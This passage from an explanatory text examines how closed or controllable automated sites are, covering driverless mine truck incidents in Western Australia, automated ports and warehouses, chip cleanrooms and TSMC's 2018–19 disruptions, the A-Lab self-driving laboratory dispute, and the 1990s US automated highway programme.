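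*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, the state's mining regulator at the time, recommends controlled entry points, signs and perimeter protection around the area where autonomous trucks operate. It also recommends that mines check their survey data and consider separate roads for light vehicles. The code's reporting rules treat safety separately from usefulness, because a mine must report a truck that fails to stop on command but not one that fails to start.

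A permission line resembles the moving limit ahead of a metro train, except that a crewed vehicle can turn into the truck's reserved path at any moment and may leave the truck too little room to stop. A proof that trucks never hit crewed vehicles must therefore assume that drivers stay out of reserved paths or enter them far enough ahead for the truck to stop.

Underground mines can largely keep people away from automated trucks by closing a tunnel. Finch, a South African diamond mine, was using automated trucks by 2006 and relied on an access control system to keep people out of the production area, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Surface pits are harder to clear of people, partly because excavators still have operators in their cabs. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that no manufacturer has successfully automated loading. Graders, service vehicles and the water carts that keep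 down dust also have to use the roads, although manufacturers are starting to automate water carts.

### When a crewed vehicle gets in the way

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks in summaries that the Western Australian regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021. The most common kind, with 18 cases, was a crewed vehicle entering a truck's permission line. Seven of these ended in a collision. The actual proportion of collisions is probably lower, because a mine is less likely to report an encounter in which the truck stopped with plenty of room.

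One collision happened during a night shift at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in August 2014. A controller had directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart tried to avoid the truck, which was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries.

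In most of the failures described so far, the model left out something in the world. At Jimblebar, it included an intersection that the people on the ground had no way to see. The code of practice published the following year lists this among the risks mines should consider.

The map can also be wrong about where a machine may go. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the control system. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a crewed drill.

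A boundary that exists only on a screen depends on the driver reading it correctly and in time. The water cart at Jimblebar had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Several of the other reports also mention screens. In one near miss, the driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line as both vehicles entered an intersection. In another, the screen was between the front seats, so the driver had to look away from the road to read it.

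Some drivers may come to rely on the trucks' brakes. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver saw the truck and trusted it to stop. The brakes are supposed to protect a driver who makes a mistake. If drivers count on them when deciding to cross, only the truck's ability to stop prevents a collision, and the truck may not stop in time on a wet road.

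### Wet roads

Ten of the 53 incidents involved a truck losing its grip on a road wet from rain or from a water cart. In one, in July 2017, an empty truck was descending a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide. It braked and slowed to 9 km/h, then left its planned path, which triggered harder braking, and slid into the roadside bank. Investigators initially attributed the slide to overwatering and found that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, add that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide.

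A short calculation shows how much depends on the road. On a slope of angle θ, the greatest braking rate that the tyres allow is

b = g(μ cos θ − sin θ),

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The braking distance is v²/2b, as for a train. The table uses the speed and slope of the 2017 incident with invented values of μ, and leaves out the reaction time.

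| Friction μ | Braking rate | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 m/s² | 23 m |
| 0.3 | 1.7 m/s² | 49 m |
| 0.2 | 0.75 m/s² | 113 m |
| below 0.12 | none | the truck cannot stop on the ramp |

Reducing the friction coefficient μ from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the braking distance almost five times as long, because countering the slope takes the same amount of grip in both cases and leaves much less for braking. A control system that assumes 0.5 on a road where μ is 0.2 will let trucks travel much too fast. Once a truck has started to slide, it also can no longer reliably reach a safe stop.

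In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain. Western Australia's director of mine safety said an unloaded truck had lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Nobody was hurt. Mining Technology pointed out that the 2015 code's only guidance on heavy rain was a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather.

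Suspending work shrinks the operational design domain, but this protects people only if someone recognises a slippery road before a truck reaches it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert, experienced driver might well notice the surface and slow down, though nobody knows whether driverless trucks slide more often than crewed ones. The mine has one advantage over a public road authority because it decides when and where to water. If it tracks its water carts, it could in principle lower the trucks' speed limit wherever a cart has just been.

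### A stopped truck that starts again

Losing radio contact should be harmless because the trucks stop, but WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a case where this went wrong. A communications trailer failed, two trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to board them and drive them away. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact and could not resume by themselves, but the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost contact and the system was keeping a protective bubble around those vehicles.

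Staff then switched off the vehicles in the area. When they switched off the last one that had lost contact, the bubble disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous task. Each sounded its horn twice and moved forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

The system had handled a lost signal safely, by continuing to operate as if the vehicle might still be there. But when the vehicle was switched off, the system operated as if there was nothing left to protect. As in the Urada case, people approached a machine that had stopped only to wait for a signal. The operators did not notice the lights on the trucks that showed they were waiting. A mode that nobody can cancel remotely, like a padlock on a switch, would have protected them better.

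Restarts after communication failures contributed to other accidents. In February 2019 at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection. After the connection returned, it reversed into a parked truck, even though its sensors had detected that truck, according to press reports. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a driverless truck hit an excavator. The chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they start up after communications outages.

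Many safety certificates would not have covered these cases, because they could happen without any part breaking. For this reason, Haight and Burgess-Limerick criticise the 2015 code for suggesting that functional safety, the discipline behind performance levels, can assure the safety of the whole operation.

### Are the mines safer?

Driverless trucks keep the driver out of danger. In May 2018, a truck with nobody inside slid from a wet part of a ramp onto a dry part and rolled onto its cab side. Between 2017 and 2025, mines in Western Australia reported five lightning strikes on haul trucks, two of which made a tyre explode, according to WorkSafe WA (2026). One of those two trucks was driverless, and the explosion damaged its empty cab.

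Figures for the overall effect are harder to interpret. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the incident rate for haul trucks at Jimblebar fell by more than 90 per cent over four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. They cite *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), an analysis of 998 incidents at a mine in Western Australia. That paper gives averages of 968 incidents per million hours for crewed trucks and 866 for driverless ones over the financial years 2014 to 2018, a difference of only 11 per cent.

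Both figures could be right, but if each kind of truck had kept its average incident rate throughout, replacing every crewed truck would have reduced incidents by only 11 per cent. A 90 per cent fall would need another cause, such as better roads and rules, or driverless trucks that improved greatly after a bad start. The two figures might also count different kinds of incident.

Driverless trucks may look worse in the comparison because more of their incidents are recorded. The driver of the light vehicle that failed to give way in January 2018 did not report it, and staff discovered the incident by replaying the truck's data. The same incident between two crewed vehicles might have left no record. Rio Tinto claims that its driverless sites have about a tenth as many near misses as its crewed ones, but the figure is the company's own.

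Pascoe and colleagues also found that the main hazard changed from the driver's awareness with crewed trucks to the condition of the road with driverless trucks. One would expect this when a mine moves part of the safety problem from the driver to the environment, which somebody else has to maintain.

### What the mine gains

Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that driverless haulage appears to have delivered the savings and productivity that mining companies expected. Their specific figures are for other machines and mostly come from companies or the trade press. One mine reported drilling 37 per cent faster with driverless rigs. Another raised the use of its bulldozers by 25 per cent once one remote operator could supervise up to four.

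Part of the gain comes from not having to stop for people. One company said that a drill operator's one-hour lunch break also involves about half an hour of travel each way. In a 12-hour shift, a rig that drills through those two hours would work 20 per cent longer, even if it drills no faster.

Some of the work moves to the control room. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a researcher who saw controllers go without a break for up to six hours, and sometimes for a whole 12-hour shift, because nobody could replace them. Mines have had trouble hiring and keeping controllers, which adds to the workload of those who stay. A controller's input can change where trucks go, so fatigue in the control room can also endanger people in the pit.

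### A port closes the middle and works at the edges

A container terminal can exclude people more thoroughly than a mine, because its loads are boxes of a few standard sizes and many of its machines run on rails. At a highly automated terminal, cranes on the quay move containers to and from driverless vehicles, which follow markers in the ground across a fenced yard. Automated cranes then stack the containers in long blocks. Lorries stay at the landward end of a block, where these cranes load and unload them.

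The people who remain work mostly at the edges. Dockworkers handle the fittings that hold containers together on a ship, and lorry drivers wait close to a crane that is lowering a heavy box. Mechanics also have to enter the yard to repair a vehicle or attend to a refrigerated container. When they do, the terminal has to stop machines in neighbouring zones too, as the Holbrook case showed.

Automating a port's yard raises output only if the yard was the bottleneck. Suppose a quay crane can handle 30 containers an hour. If the automated yard can deliver 36, the ship still receives 30, and if software problems reduce the yard to 24, the crane has to wait.

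The savings depend on volume too. If automation adds €20 million a year in equipment costs and saves €25 in labour per container, the terminal needs to handle 800,000 containers a year to break even. Any claim about the cost of automation should therefore include the terminal's volume and wages.

Much of that saving would come from dockworkers' wages. Their unions have gone on strike against automation and negotiated contracts that restrict it. A contract might allow remote-controlled cranes but require a person at the controls of each one. If that reduced the saving in the example to €10 per container, the break-even volume would rise to two million, since the owner would still have to pay for the fences and sensors.

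### A warehouse floor without people

In one common warehouse design, small robots on a fenced floor lift shelving units from below and carry them to the edge, where people pick out the goods. Each robot reads codes on the floor to work out where it is. The robots don't need to recognise a customer's order or grasp a teapot, because the people at the edge handle the varied goods.

Technicians still enter a closed-off warehouse when things fall off shelves or robots break down. They may wear a vest with a transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down or stop. The vest does the same job as the transmitter on a mine's water cart and has the same weakness, because the robots may not detect a technician who has no vest or whose vest has a flat battery.

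Suppose technicians enter each warehouse 20 times a day and one entry in 10,000 happens without a working vest. A company with 100 such warehouses would have an unprotected entry every five days on average. It could reduce the number by fitting gates that open only after receiving the vest's signal, and by stopping the robots if the signal disappears while the technician is still inside.

Keeping people out does not remove dangers that start among the machines. In some grocery warehouses, battery-powered robots run close together on top of a dense grid of storage bins. If a battery or charger catches fire, there is plenty to burn, and firefighters may have trouble reaching it. A specification that only requires that no robot hits a person would still be met throughout such a fire, so the operator also needs detectors, sprinklers and a way to divide the grid.

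Injuries can also increase outside the robot zone. Suppose a worker who used to walk between shelves and pick 100 items an hour now stands at a station and picks 300. If each pick carries the same risk of strain, the risk per hour triples while the risk per item stays the same. Critics who count injuries per hour and a company that counts them per parcel could then draw different conclusions from the same records. A higher injury rate at robotic warehouses would not by itself show that robots caused the difference, because sites may also differ in the weight of their goods, the length of their shifts and how carefully they record injuries.

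Some newer warehouse robots work in the same aisles as staff. This avoids the expense of a separate floor and suits buildings that the operator cannot easily rebuild. But like the unfenced arms described earlier, these robots have to detect people and keep a safe distance, and they have to do it while moving around.

### How the sites compare

| | Surface mine | Automated port yard | Robot-only warehouse floor |
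|---|---|---|---|
| Control of entry | Gates and rules, with many crewed vehicles inside | A fence, with people at the quay and the lorry exchange | A fence, with occasional technicians |
| Variety of goods | Mostly loose rock | Containers of a few sizes | Many products, carried on standard shelves or in bins |
| Weather | Rain changes the braking distance, and lightning can strike | High wind can stop the cranes | Little effect indoors |
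| Cost of stopping | Haulage stops, and the excavators soon have to wait | A ship may leave late | Orders go out late |

Of the three, the warehouse floor is the closest to a closed environment and the surface mine is the most open. The mine's owner could close it off further by building separate roads, but would have to keep rebuilding them because digging changes the pit's shape.

A stop also disrupts less work if only part of the site has to stop. A warehouse can divide its floor into zones, so that a technician's visit halts only one part of it. A mine can try the same with its roads, but when a truck breaks down on the only ramp out of a pit, the other trucks must wait or pass it. In October 2018, a mine in Western Australia set up a single passing lane so that trucks could get around one that had broken down. A worker then restarted the broken-down truck and drove it up the ramp before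 it was fully broadcasting its position, and a passing driverless truck collided with it.

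## How completely can a factory or laboratory be controlled?

The owner of a chip factory controls the air, the temperature and even the vibration of the floor, whereas a mine's owner can't keep rain off the roads. The factory works on *wafers*, thin silicon discs that each carry many chips. Its boundary mainly protects the wafers from people, unlike the fence of a robot cell, which keeps people safe. The specification therefore requires that no particle, chemical or shock spoil the product.

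### Why chipmakers pay for clean air

Suppose a chip takes 1,000 production steps and a fault in any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the share of good chips is p¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Success rate per step | Good chips after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

Moving from the first row to the second gives the owner about two and a half times as many chips to sell from the same machines. This matters a great deal because the machines are so expensive. *Data explosion driving demand for Japanese company that moves chips in factories* (The National, 2022) reports that Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC together committed about $70 billion to new equipment and facilities for that year. The next tenfold improvement adds less than 10 per cent to output, so at some point further cleaning costs more than it earns.

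The calculation assumes that faults occur independently, but a bad batch of chemicals can spoil thousands of wafers at once. An average success rate is a poor guide to such losses.

imec's *Inside the cleanroom*, an introduction by a Belgian research institute, describes how a plant keeps particles away from the wafers. Filtered air flows down from the ceiling and carries particles out through vents in the floor. The pressure inside is higher than outside, so clean air flows out when somebody opens a door. This boundary therefore keeps working while the door is open, unlike a locked gate. Deep pillars keep vibration out of the building. Workers wear gowns, gloves and masks, leave off makeup and jewellery, and move slowly to avoid stirring up particles.

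Cleanrooms normally run day and night because restoring these conditions every morning would cost too much. A robot arm can usually be made safe by switching it off, with little loss, but switching off a cleanroom means losing the controlled environment.

ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015) grades the air from Class 1, the cleanest, to Class 9. The limits that ISO sets closely fit the formula

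C = 10<sup>N</sup> × (0.1 / D)<sup>2.08</sup>,

where N is the class and C is the highest permitted number of particles per cubic metre that measure D micrometres or more.

| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 µm or more | Particles of 0.5 µm or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | no limit given |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 |
| 9 | no limit given | 35,200,000 |

Class 5 is common in chipmaking, and imec calls it 10,000 times cleaner than typical city air. But a class is only a partial guarantee. The sampling method gives at least 95 per cent confidence that 90 per cent of the room's area meets the limit, so a small part of the room may exceed it. The classes also don't cover particles smaller than 0.1 micrometres, though a particle half that size is about ten times as wide as the smallest parts of a modern transistor. ISO adds that the classes can't show the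 particles' chemical nature or whether they are alive.

### From a clean room to a clean box

Early chip plants kept the whole working area at Class 3 or 4, because people carried wafers around in open cassettes and handled them with tweezers. Wright's *Material handling trends in semiconductor cleanrooms* describes how the industry moved away from this. Wright worked for Asyst, which sold wafer-handling equipment, so he had a commercial interest in the change, but his account matches others from the time.

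The main step was to put the wafers in a sealed box with its own clean air. Jamieson and Parikh's patent on the idea, *System for integrated circuit processing*, claims that it cuts particle contamination by up to ten times compared with ordinary cleanroom handling. Masi's *Clean breakthrough* credits these boxes with better cleanliness at lower cost, but explains that the design couldn't be scaled up for 300 mm wafers. For those, the industry adopted a pod that holds 25 wafers and opens at the front. The pod docks at a standard port on each machine, and the wafers pass into the machine without exposure to the room's air.

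The room itself can then be dirtier. Semiconductor Digest's *Stepping Boldly into The Next Frontier* describes two early plants for 300 mm wafers. TSMC kept the inside of its pods and machine enclosures at Class 2, while the Japanese manufacturer Trecenti built a Class 6 room, which allows 10,000 times as many particles as Class 2.

Shrinking the clean space saves money because air handling takes up so much of the building. Kiel University's *Cleanrooms* shows a cross-section of a traditional cleanroom in which the area where people make chips is small and most of the rest moves or conditions air. In a hypothetical plant, 10,000 pods of 0.05 cubic metres would hold a total of 500 cubic metres of air, while a room of 20,000 square metres with a five-metre ceiling would hold 100,000. The machines need clean enclosures too, but the total volume is far smaller than the room's.

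Semiconductor Digest's *300mm theory and practice* repeats anecdotes that sealed pods can protect wafers from ordinary air for weeks, but reports concern that the plastic gives off vapours and that the pod traps contaminants from earlier processing. Wright adds that some newer materials must be kept away from water and even oxygen, so certain pods and shelves are flushed with inert gas. Flushing a whole room would be hard because the people in it need oxygen.

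Vehicles carry the pods between machines on their own ceiling track, so they don't have to avoid people on the floor. Those made by the Japanese company Daifuku travel 320 metres a minute without shaking their contents, and a routing system plans paths for hundreds of containers so that they don't jam. A single controller runs the whole system. The system costs less than one of the most advanced chipmaking machines, according to The National.

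### What still got into TSMC's plants

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a computer virus began disrupting machines in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. According to TSMC (2018), somebody made a mistake while installing software on a new machine, and the virus spread once the machine joined the company's network. About 80 per cent of the affected machines were working again by the afternoon of 5 August, and the rest by the next day.

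The new machine had arrived with the malicious software already on it, and TSMC's firewalls did not stop the software from spreading inside the company. TSMC put the loss at NT$2,596 million (US$85 million). It responded with an automated system to keep unprotected machines from being installed, and with stronger controls on traffic between machines and between factories. The traffic controls are the more general measure, because they limit the damage from an infection that the entry check misses.

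Five months later, a chemical supplier delivered a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers, that contained an abnormally treated component. This created a foreign polymer in the coating. TSMC (2019) noticed only when the share of good chips fell below normal, and it had to scrap more wafers than it first estimated. The delay increased the loss because a factory can put many wafers through a faulty step before the first one reaches a test that reveals the fault.

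TSMC expected US$550 million of revenue to be delayed until the next quarter. It recorded a smaller loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about US$111 million at the exchange rate it used for the virus. It tightened its checks on incoming materials and inspected wafers more closely during production.

In both cases the harmful thing came in by an approved route. A factory has to let in new machines and chemicals, and it can only test them for faults that somebody has thought of or that a general test happens to reveal. Air filters are different, because they catch particles without anyone needing to know their source.

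TSMC could recover from these failures because they only cost money and delayed deliveries. It expected to ship the chips held up by the virus in the following quarter. Letting in something harmful twice in six months may be acceptable for a chip factory, but it would be alarming if each failure could kill somebody.

### How long can a factory run without people?

A *lights-out* or *dark* factory runs without people on the production floor, so in principle the owner can switch off the lights. It needs enough material for the whole unattended period, somewhere to put finished parts, and machines that detect their own faults and stop. Stopping a machine is usually safe when nobody is nearby, so the practical limit is how much production is lost with each stop.

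How completely a factory can be controlled depends heavily on how its machines are connected. Suppose a factory has 50 machines, each of which stops about once in 500 hours and then waits for a technician. If every machine has its own supply of material and works separately, an eight-hour night without staff loses less than 1 per cent of production. If the 50 machines form a single line with no stock between them, one stoppage halts the whole line. The line gets through the night without a stop only 45 per cent of the time, and it loses about 31 per cent of production on average. A successful night of unattended metal cutting on separate machines is therefore weak evidence that a company could run an assembly line without staff, even with equally reliable machines.

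Claims that a factory runs without people need the same care. It may be unattended only at night, or only in one hall, while a day shift loads material and clears faults. The useful figures are the time between human interventions and the hours people still work, including on maintenance and at the edges of the automated area.

How completely a chip factory is controlled can depend on which part of it is considered. A consultant told The National that "human hands never touch the product" and that people are there only to maintain the machines. But TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* reports that equipment for packing and unpacking wafers, which the company had installed across its Taiwanese factories by January 2022, could save an average of 13 million manual tasks a year, or more than 35,000 a day. The consultant could be right about wafers in production even though people were still doing a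 lot of work as wafers entered and left the factory.

### A laboratory that chooses its own experiments

A *self-driving laboratory* combines robots that carry out experiments with software that uses the results to choose the next ones. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders this way. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works:

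1. Machines weigh out powdered ingredients, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and dry the mixture in a crucible.
2. A robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into a furnace, which holds them at the chosen temperature for four hours.
3. Another arm grinds each cooled sample and puts it in an instrument that measures how it scatters X-rays.
4. Software estimates which substances the sample contains. If the target makes up half the sample or less, the software chooses another recipe.

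Software trained on published recipes proposes up to five initial attempts for each target. If they all fail, another program uses calculated reaction energies and the laboratory's own results to look for a better route.

The team also chose targets to suit the equipment. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, which together with other filters left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, where the robots handle samples. The team then picked 57 whose ingredients were readily available. The A-Lab's success rate therefore applies to a small, favourable group of materials.

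People still load ingredients and containers, clean sample holders and deal with equipment faults. The stations' fault rate averaged about 3.9 per cent over a year and a half. If that rate applied to each sample at each of the three stations, about one sample in nine would need human help. This is acceptable because a technician can fix one station while the others keep working. The team connected only the control computer to the internet to protect the equipment from outside software.

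The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* had described the $2 million laboratory as able to create and test up to 200 samples a day. Each X-ray scan in the study took eight minutes, so a single instrument running nonstop could measure at most 180 samples a day.

The corrected paper reports that the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets. Only 30 per cent of the recipes worked, so most targets needed several attempts. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Researchers obtained two of these 11 by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which the software could not order. For three other targets, the calculations that predicted a stable material were probably wrong, so the robots may have carried out every step correctly and failed because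 the material could not be made.

### Correct handling and disputed results

The paper originally claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the materials was new. They found problems with the analysis of 35 of the 36 materials classed as full successes, and more than one problem for some of them.

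| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are arranged as predicted | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerns the arrangement of atoms. In the predicted materials, each element occupies its own set of positions in the crystal. Many known materials contain the same elements in the same proportions as a predicted one, but two of the elements are mixed at random over the same positions. To claim a new material, a chemist has to show that the sample has the predicted order.

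X-rays sometimes can't show this. One of the targets contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally because they have almost the same number of electrons, so the predicted material and a known disordered one produce nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues found that the known material, which is in the same family as the pigment Naples yellow, explained the measurement well together with tin oxide.

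Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also removed a material that had been in the software's training data by mistake. These 36 are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

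The critics were largely right about novelty. But the reanalysis is stronger evidence on whether the A-Lab made its targets, because reviewers checked it and it used the original measurements. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were definitive. However, the corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so a laboratory can succeed by making a substance that chemists already knew.

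Better robots would not have settled the dispute. If the A-Lab had made the tin and antimony sample a hundred times, it would have obtained nearly the same pattern each time, open to the same two interpretations. Repetition reduces random errors in weighing or heating, but it can't help a measurement distinguish between the two interpretations. For that, the laboratory needs a different instrument or a chemist who thinks of the alternative explanation.

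### Robots for instruments made for people

The A-Lab's designers built its stations around a fixed sequence of tasks. Medra, a company in San Francisco, puts general-purpose robot arms beside instruments designed for people. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* describes about a hundred arms on one floor, with cameras on the arms and benches, and a small mobile robot that brings supplies. The reporter noticed chairs still turning after the mobile robot bumped into them.

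Medra's founder, Michelle Lee, first tried the more closed approach. From 2022 to 2024 she worked on standard boxes for growing cells, hoping to sell them to many customers. But every laboratory wanted the work done differently, so she ended all the trials. More than 85 per cent of Medra's customers now ask for something the company has never done. A chip plant can justify a specialised environment because it repeats the same steps on huge numbers of wafers, but a research laboratory may need a procedure only a few times.

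Customers describe their experiment to a software agent, which asks questions, simulates the set-up and runs the procedure virtually before a robot arm moves. Another agent reads the results and can rewrite the procedure, by itself or after a person approves the change. In one test Lee describes, a customer's antibodies did not bind to their target. The agent proposed two explanations, designed an experiment to tell them apart, and added a mixing step, after which binding rose to more than 70 per cent. This is the company's account of a single success, so it doesn't show how often such changes help or how often the agent gets them wrong. Lee's goal is to raise the share of biotechnology tasks that robots can do from 5 to 75 per cent.

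Medra's system can detect a missing plate or a dropped pipette tip, but it can't tell one colourless liquid from another. People still unpack and load the supplies. If someone loads the wrong clear liquid, the experiment will be wrong even if the arms carry out every step perfectly and record it in detail. Barcodes can catch a misplaced bottle, but not a bottle that the supplier filled with the wrong liquid. To catch that error, the laboratory would have to test the liquid or regularly run an experiment with a known answer.

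### Limits for an unattended laboratory

Most automated work on biological production processes still needs considerable human supervision. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) place it at levels 1 to 2 on a scale from 0, no autonomy, to 5, an AI scientist. They expect most laboratories to fully automate a few core processes and leave rarer tasks partly or wholly to people, because some are too unusual or expensive to automate. Language models can already turn a scientist's goal into instructions for equipment, but the review notes that it is still unclear how often they fail in regular use.

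An unattended laboratory might also make a virus more dangerous or produce an illegal drug, a concern that hardly arises in a chip plant. Helleckes and colleagues consider this unlikely but think laboratories must guard against it. Controlling the environment well does not prevent this by itself, since it makes a harmful procedure as reliable as a harmless one.

The review recommends three safeguards. The laboratory should define which actions the software may take by itself and which it may only suggest. It should require a person to check any measurement outside the expected range. The system should also keep a record of what it measured, proposed and did. The first safeguard could prevent some harm if the equipment enforces it, for instance by not running certain procedures without a person's approval, while the record mostly helps after something has gone wrong.

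The A-Lab dispute shows a gap in the check on unusual measurements. The pattern from the tin and antimony sample was close to the one the software predicted, so a rule that sends unexpected results to a chemist would probably have missed it. A laboratory could also have people review a random selection of ordinary results, and every result that supports an important claim.

Limiting the stock of ingredients is a more physical safeguard, because robots can't use a chemical that isn't in the building. It works best for products that need a rare ingredient with no substitute. For other products, the designer would have to know everything the available chemicals could form when combined in any order, at any temperature the equipment allows. That is far harder than listing where a robot arm can reach. Living material makes this even harder, because cells multiply and mutate.

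A model of a small experiment may also fail at production scale. Helleckes and colleagues report that self-driving laboratories show most promise with volumes of about 1 to 250 millilitres, whereas later stages of production use roughly 50 to 200,000 litres. Liquids mix differently in a large tank, and the monitoring instruments also differ. A company can reproduce the temperature and timing of a small experiment exactly and still get a different result.

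Engineers can control movement, cleanliness and timing well because they know in advance what they want and can measure any departure from it. They can't fully specify the result of a new experiment, because the main reason to run one is to learn something they don't already know.

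## Should roads be rebuilt for self-driving vehicles?

A chipmaker pays for its clean air and keeps the profit. But governments build roads, millions of people buy their own vehicles, and cyclists, pedestrians and delivery vans share the space. Rebuilding a road for automated cars therefore takes agreement among parties who pay and gain very different amounts. The United States tried to get that agreement in the 1990s.

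### The automated highway

In 1991 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and to have a first road or test track in operation by 1997. The department gave the work to a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors and PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent review by the Transportation Research Board, put the federal budget at about $20 million a year for seven years. Government Technology reported a goal of public use by 2020.

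The most ambitious design gave automated cars their own lanes, with barriers to keep out other traffic, animals and debris. Such a lane resembles a metro track, except that cars enter from ordinary roads, in whatever condition their owners have kept them. Early studies for the programme concluded that the system might have to check cars as they entered and keep testing them during the trip. It would also have to make sure that the driver was ready before handing back control.

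The consortium demonstrated its system in August 1997 on 7.6 miles (12 km) of car-pool lanes near San Diego, separated from the rest of the freeway by concrete barriers. Eight Buicks drove at freeway speed in a *platoon*, a closely spaced group. Radar kept them 21 feet (6.4 metres) apart, and sensors followed magnets in the road surface to keep them in their lane (ScienceBlog, 1997).

Platoons increase capacity because each car takes up less road. Suppose that cars 5 metres long travel at 100 km/h in platoons of eight, with 6.4 metres between cars. Between platoons there are 60 metres, roughly what a car needs to brake hard to a stop. Each platoon then occupies

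8 × 5 + 7 × 6.4 + 60 ≈ 145 metres

of lane, and the lane carries 8 × 100,000 / 145, or about 5,500 cars an hour. If every car kept 60 metres from the one ahead, the lane would carry only about 1,500.

Driving this close together is less dangerous than it looks. Suppose two cars start braking at the same moment, the front one at 7 m/s² and the rear one at only 5 m/s². With a gap of 6.4 metres, they collide at a speed difference of about 18 km/h. With 15 metres, the difference has longer to build up and reaches 28 km/h, while from 22 metres upwards the rear car stops in time. Similarly, in the consortium's models, at most traffic levels, platooned cars collided more often than automated cars that cooperated but drove separately, though fewer of their collisions were at high speed.

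Later estimates of the gain in capacity are lower than the consortium's. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) found a gain of 54 per cent when every vehicle in a managed lane had the necessary equipment. *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), part of a Texas Department of Transportation planning manual, allows for a gain of up to 33 per cent if all cars are automated.

| Estimate | Human drivers, vehicles per lane per hour | Automated vehicles, per lane per hour |
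|---|---|---|
| Consortium, platoons in their own lane | 2,200 | 2,300 to 11,000 |
| Consortium, separate automated cars in their own lane | 2,200 | 1,500 to 5,000 |
| U.S. Department of Transportation | 2,073 | 3,190 |
| TxDOT | 2,400 | up to 3,200 |

The consortium's highest figure, 11,000 cars an hour, is hard to believe. At 100 km/h, it leaves 9.1 metres of lane for each car. In platoons of 20, with 60 metres between platoons, cars within a platoon would be little more than a metre apart. The models also excluded trucks and cars joining or leaving the lane along the way.

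### Why federal support ended

In December 1997, four months after the demonstration, the department told the consortium that all funding would stop the following September. It wanted to spend the money on devices that could reach the market sooner, such as collision warnings, and a gap in transport legislation had left it short of research funds.

The Transportation Research Board committee agreed with the decision. It thought nobody could have chosen a national design in seven years, given the unresolved legal, political and technical questions. It also criticised the department for asking one body both to promote automated highways and to evaluate them. The committee thought the consortium tended to emphasise findings that favoured early deployment, which is another reason to treat the consortium's capacity figures with caution.

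State and local officials disliked the expense of automated lanes and expected political trouble over roads that only some drivers could use. Others pointed out that the extra cars carried by an automated lane would exit onto ordinary streets, where the congestion may reappear.

The safety benefit was also limited because urban interstate highways, the obvious place for automated lanes, had only 5 per cent of US fatal crashes, despite carrying nearly 15 per cent of the traffic. The programme's early studies estimated that automation could prevent 26 to 85 per cent of crashes on these roads. If this also held for fatal crashes, automating every urban interstate would have prevented 1 to 4 per cent of the national total. Rural roads had a disproportionate share of the deaths, but few people proposed rebuilding them.

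### Lanes without cars, cars without lanes

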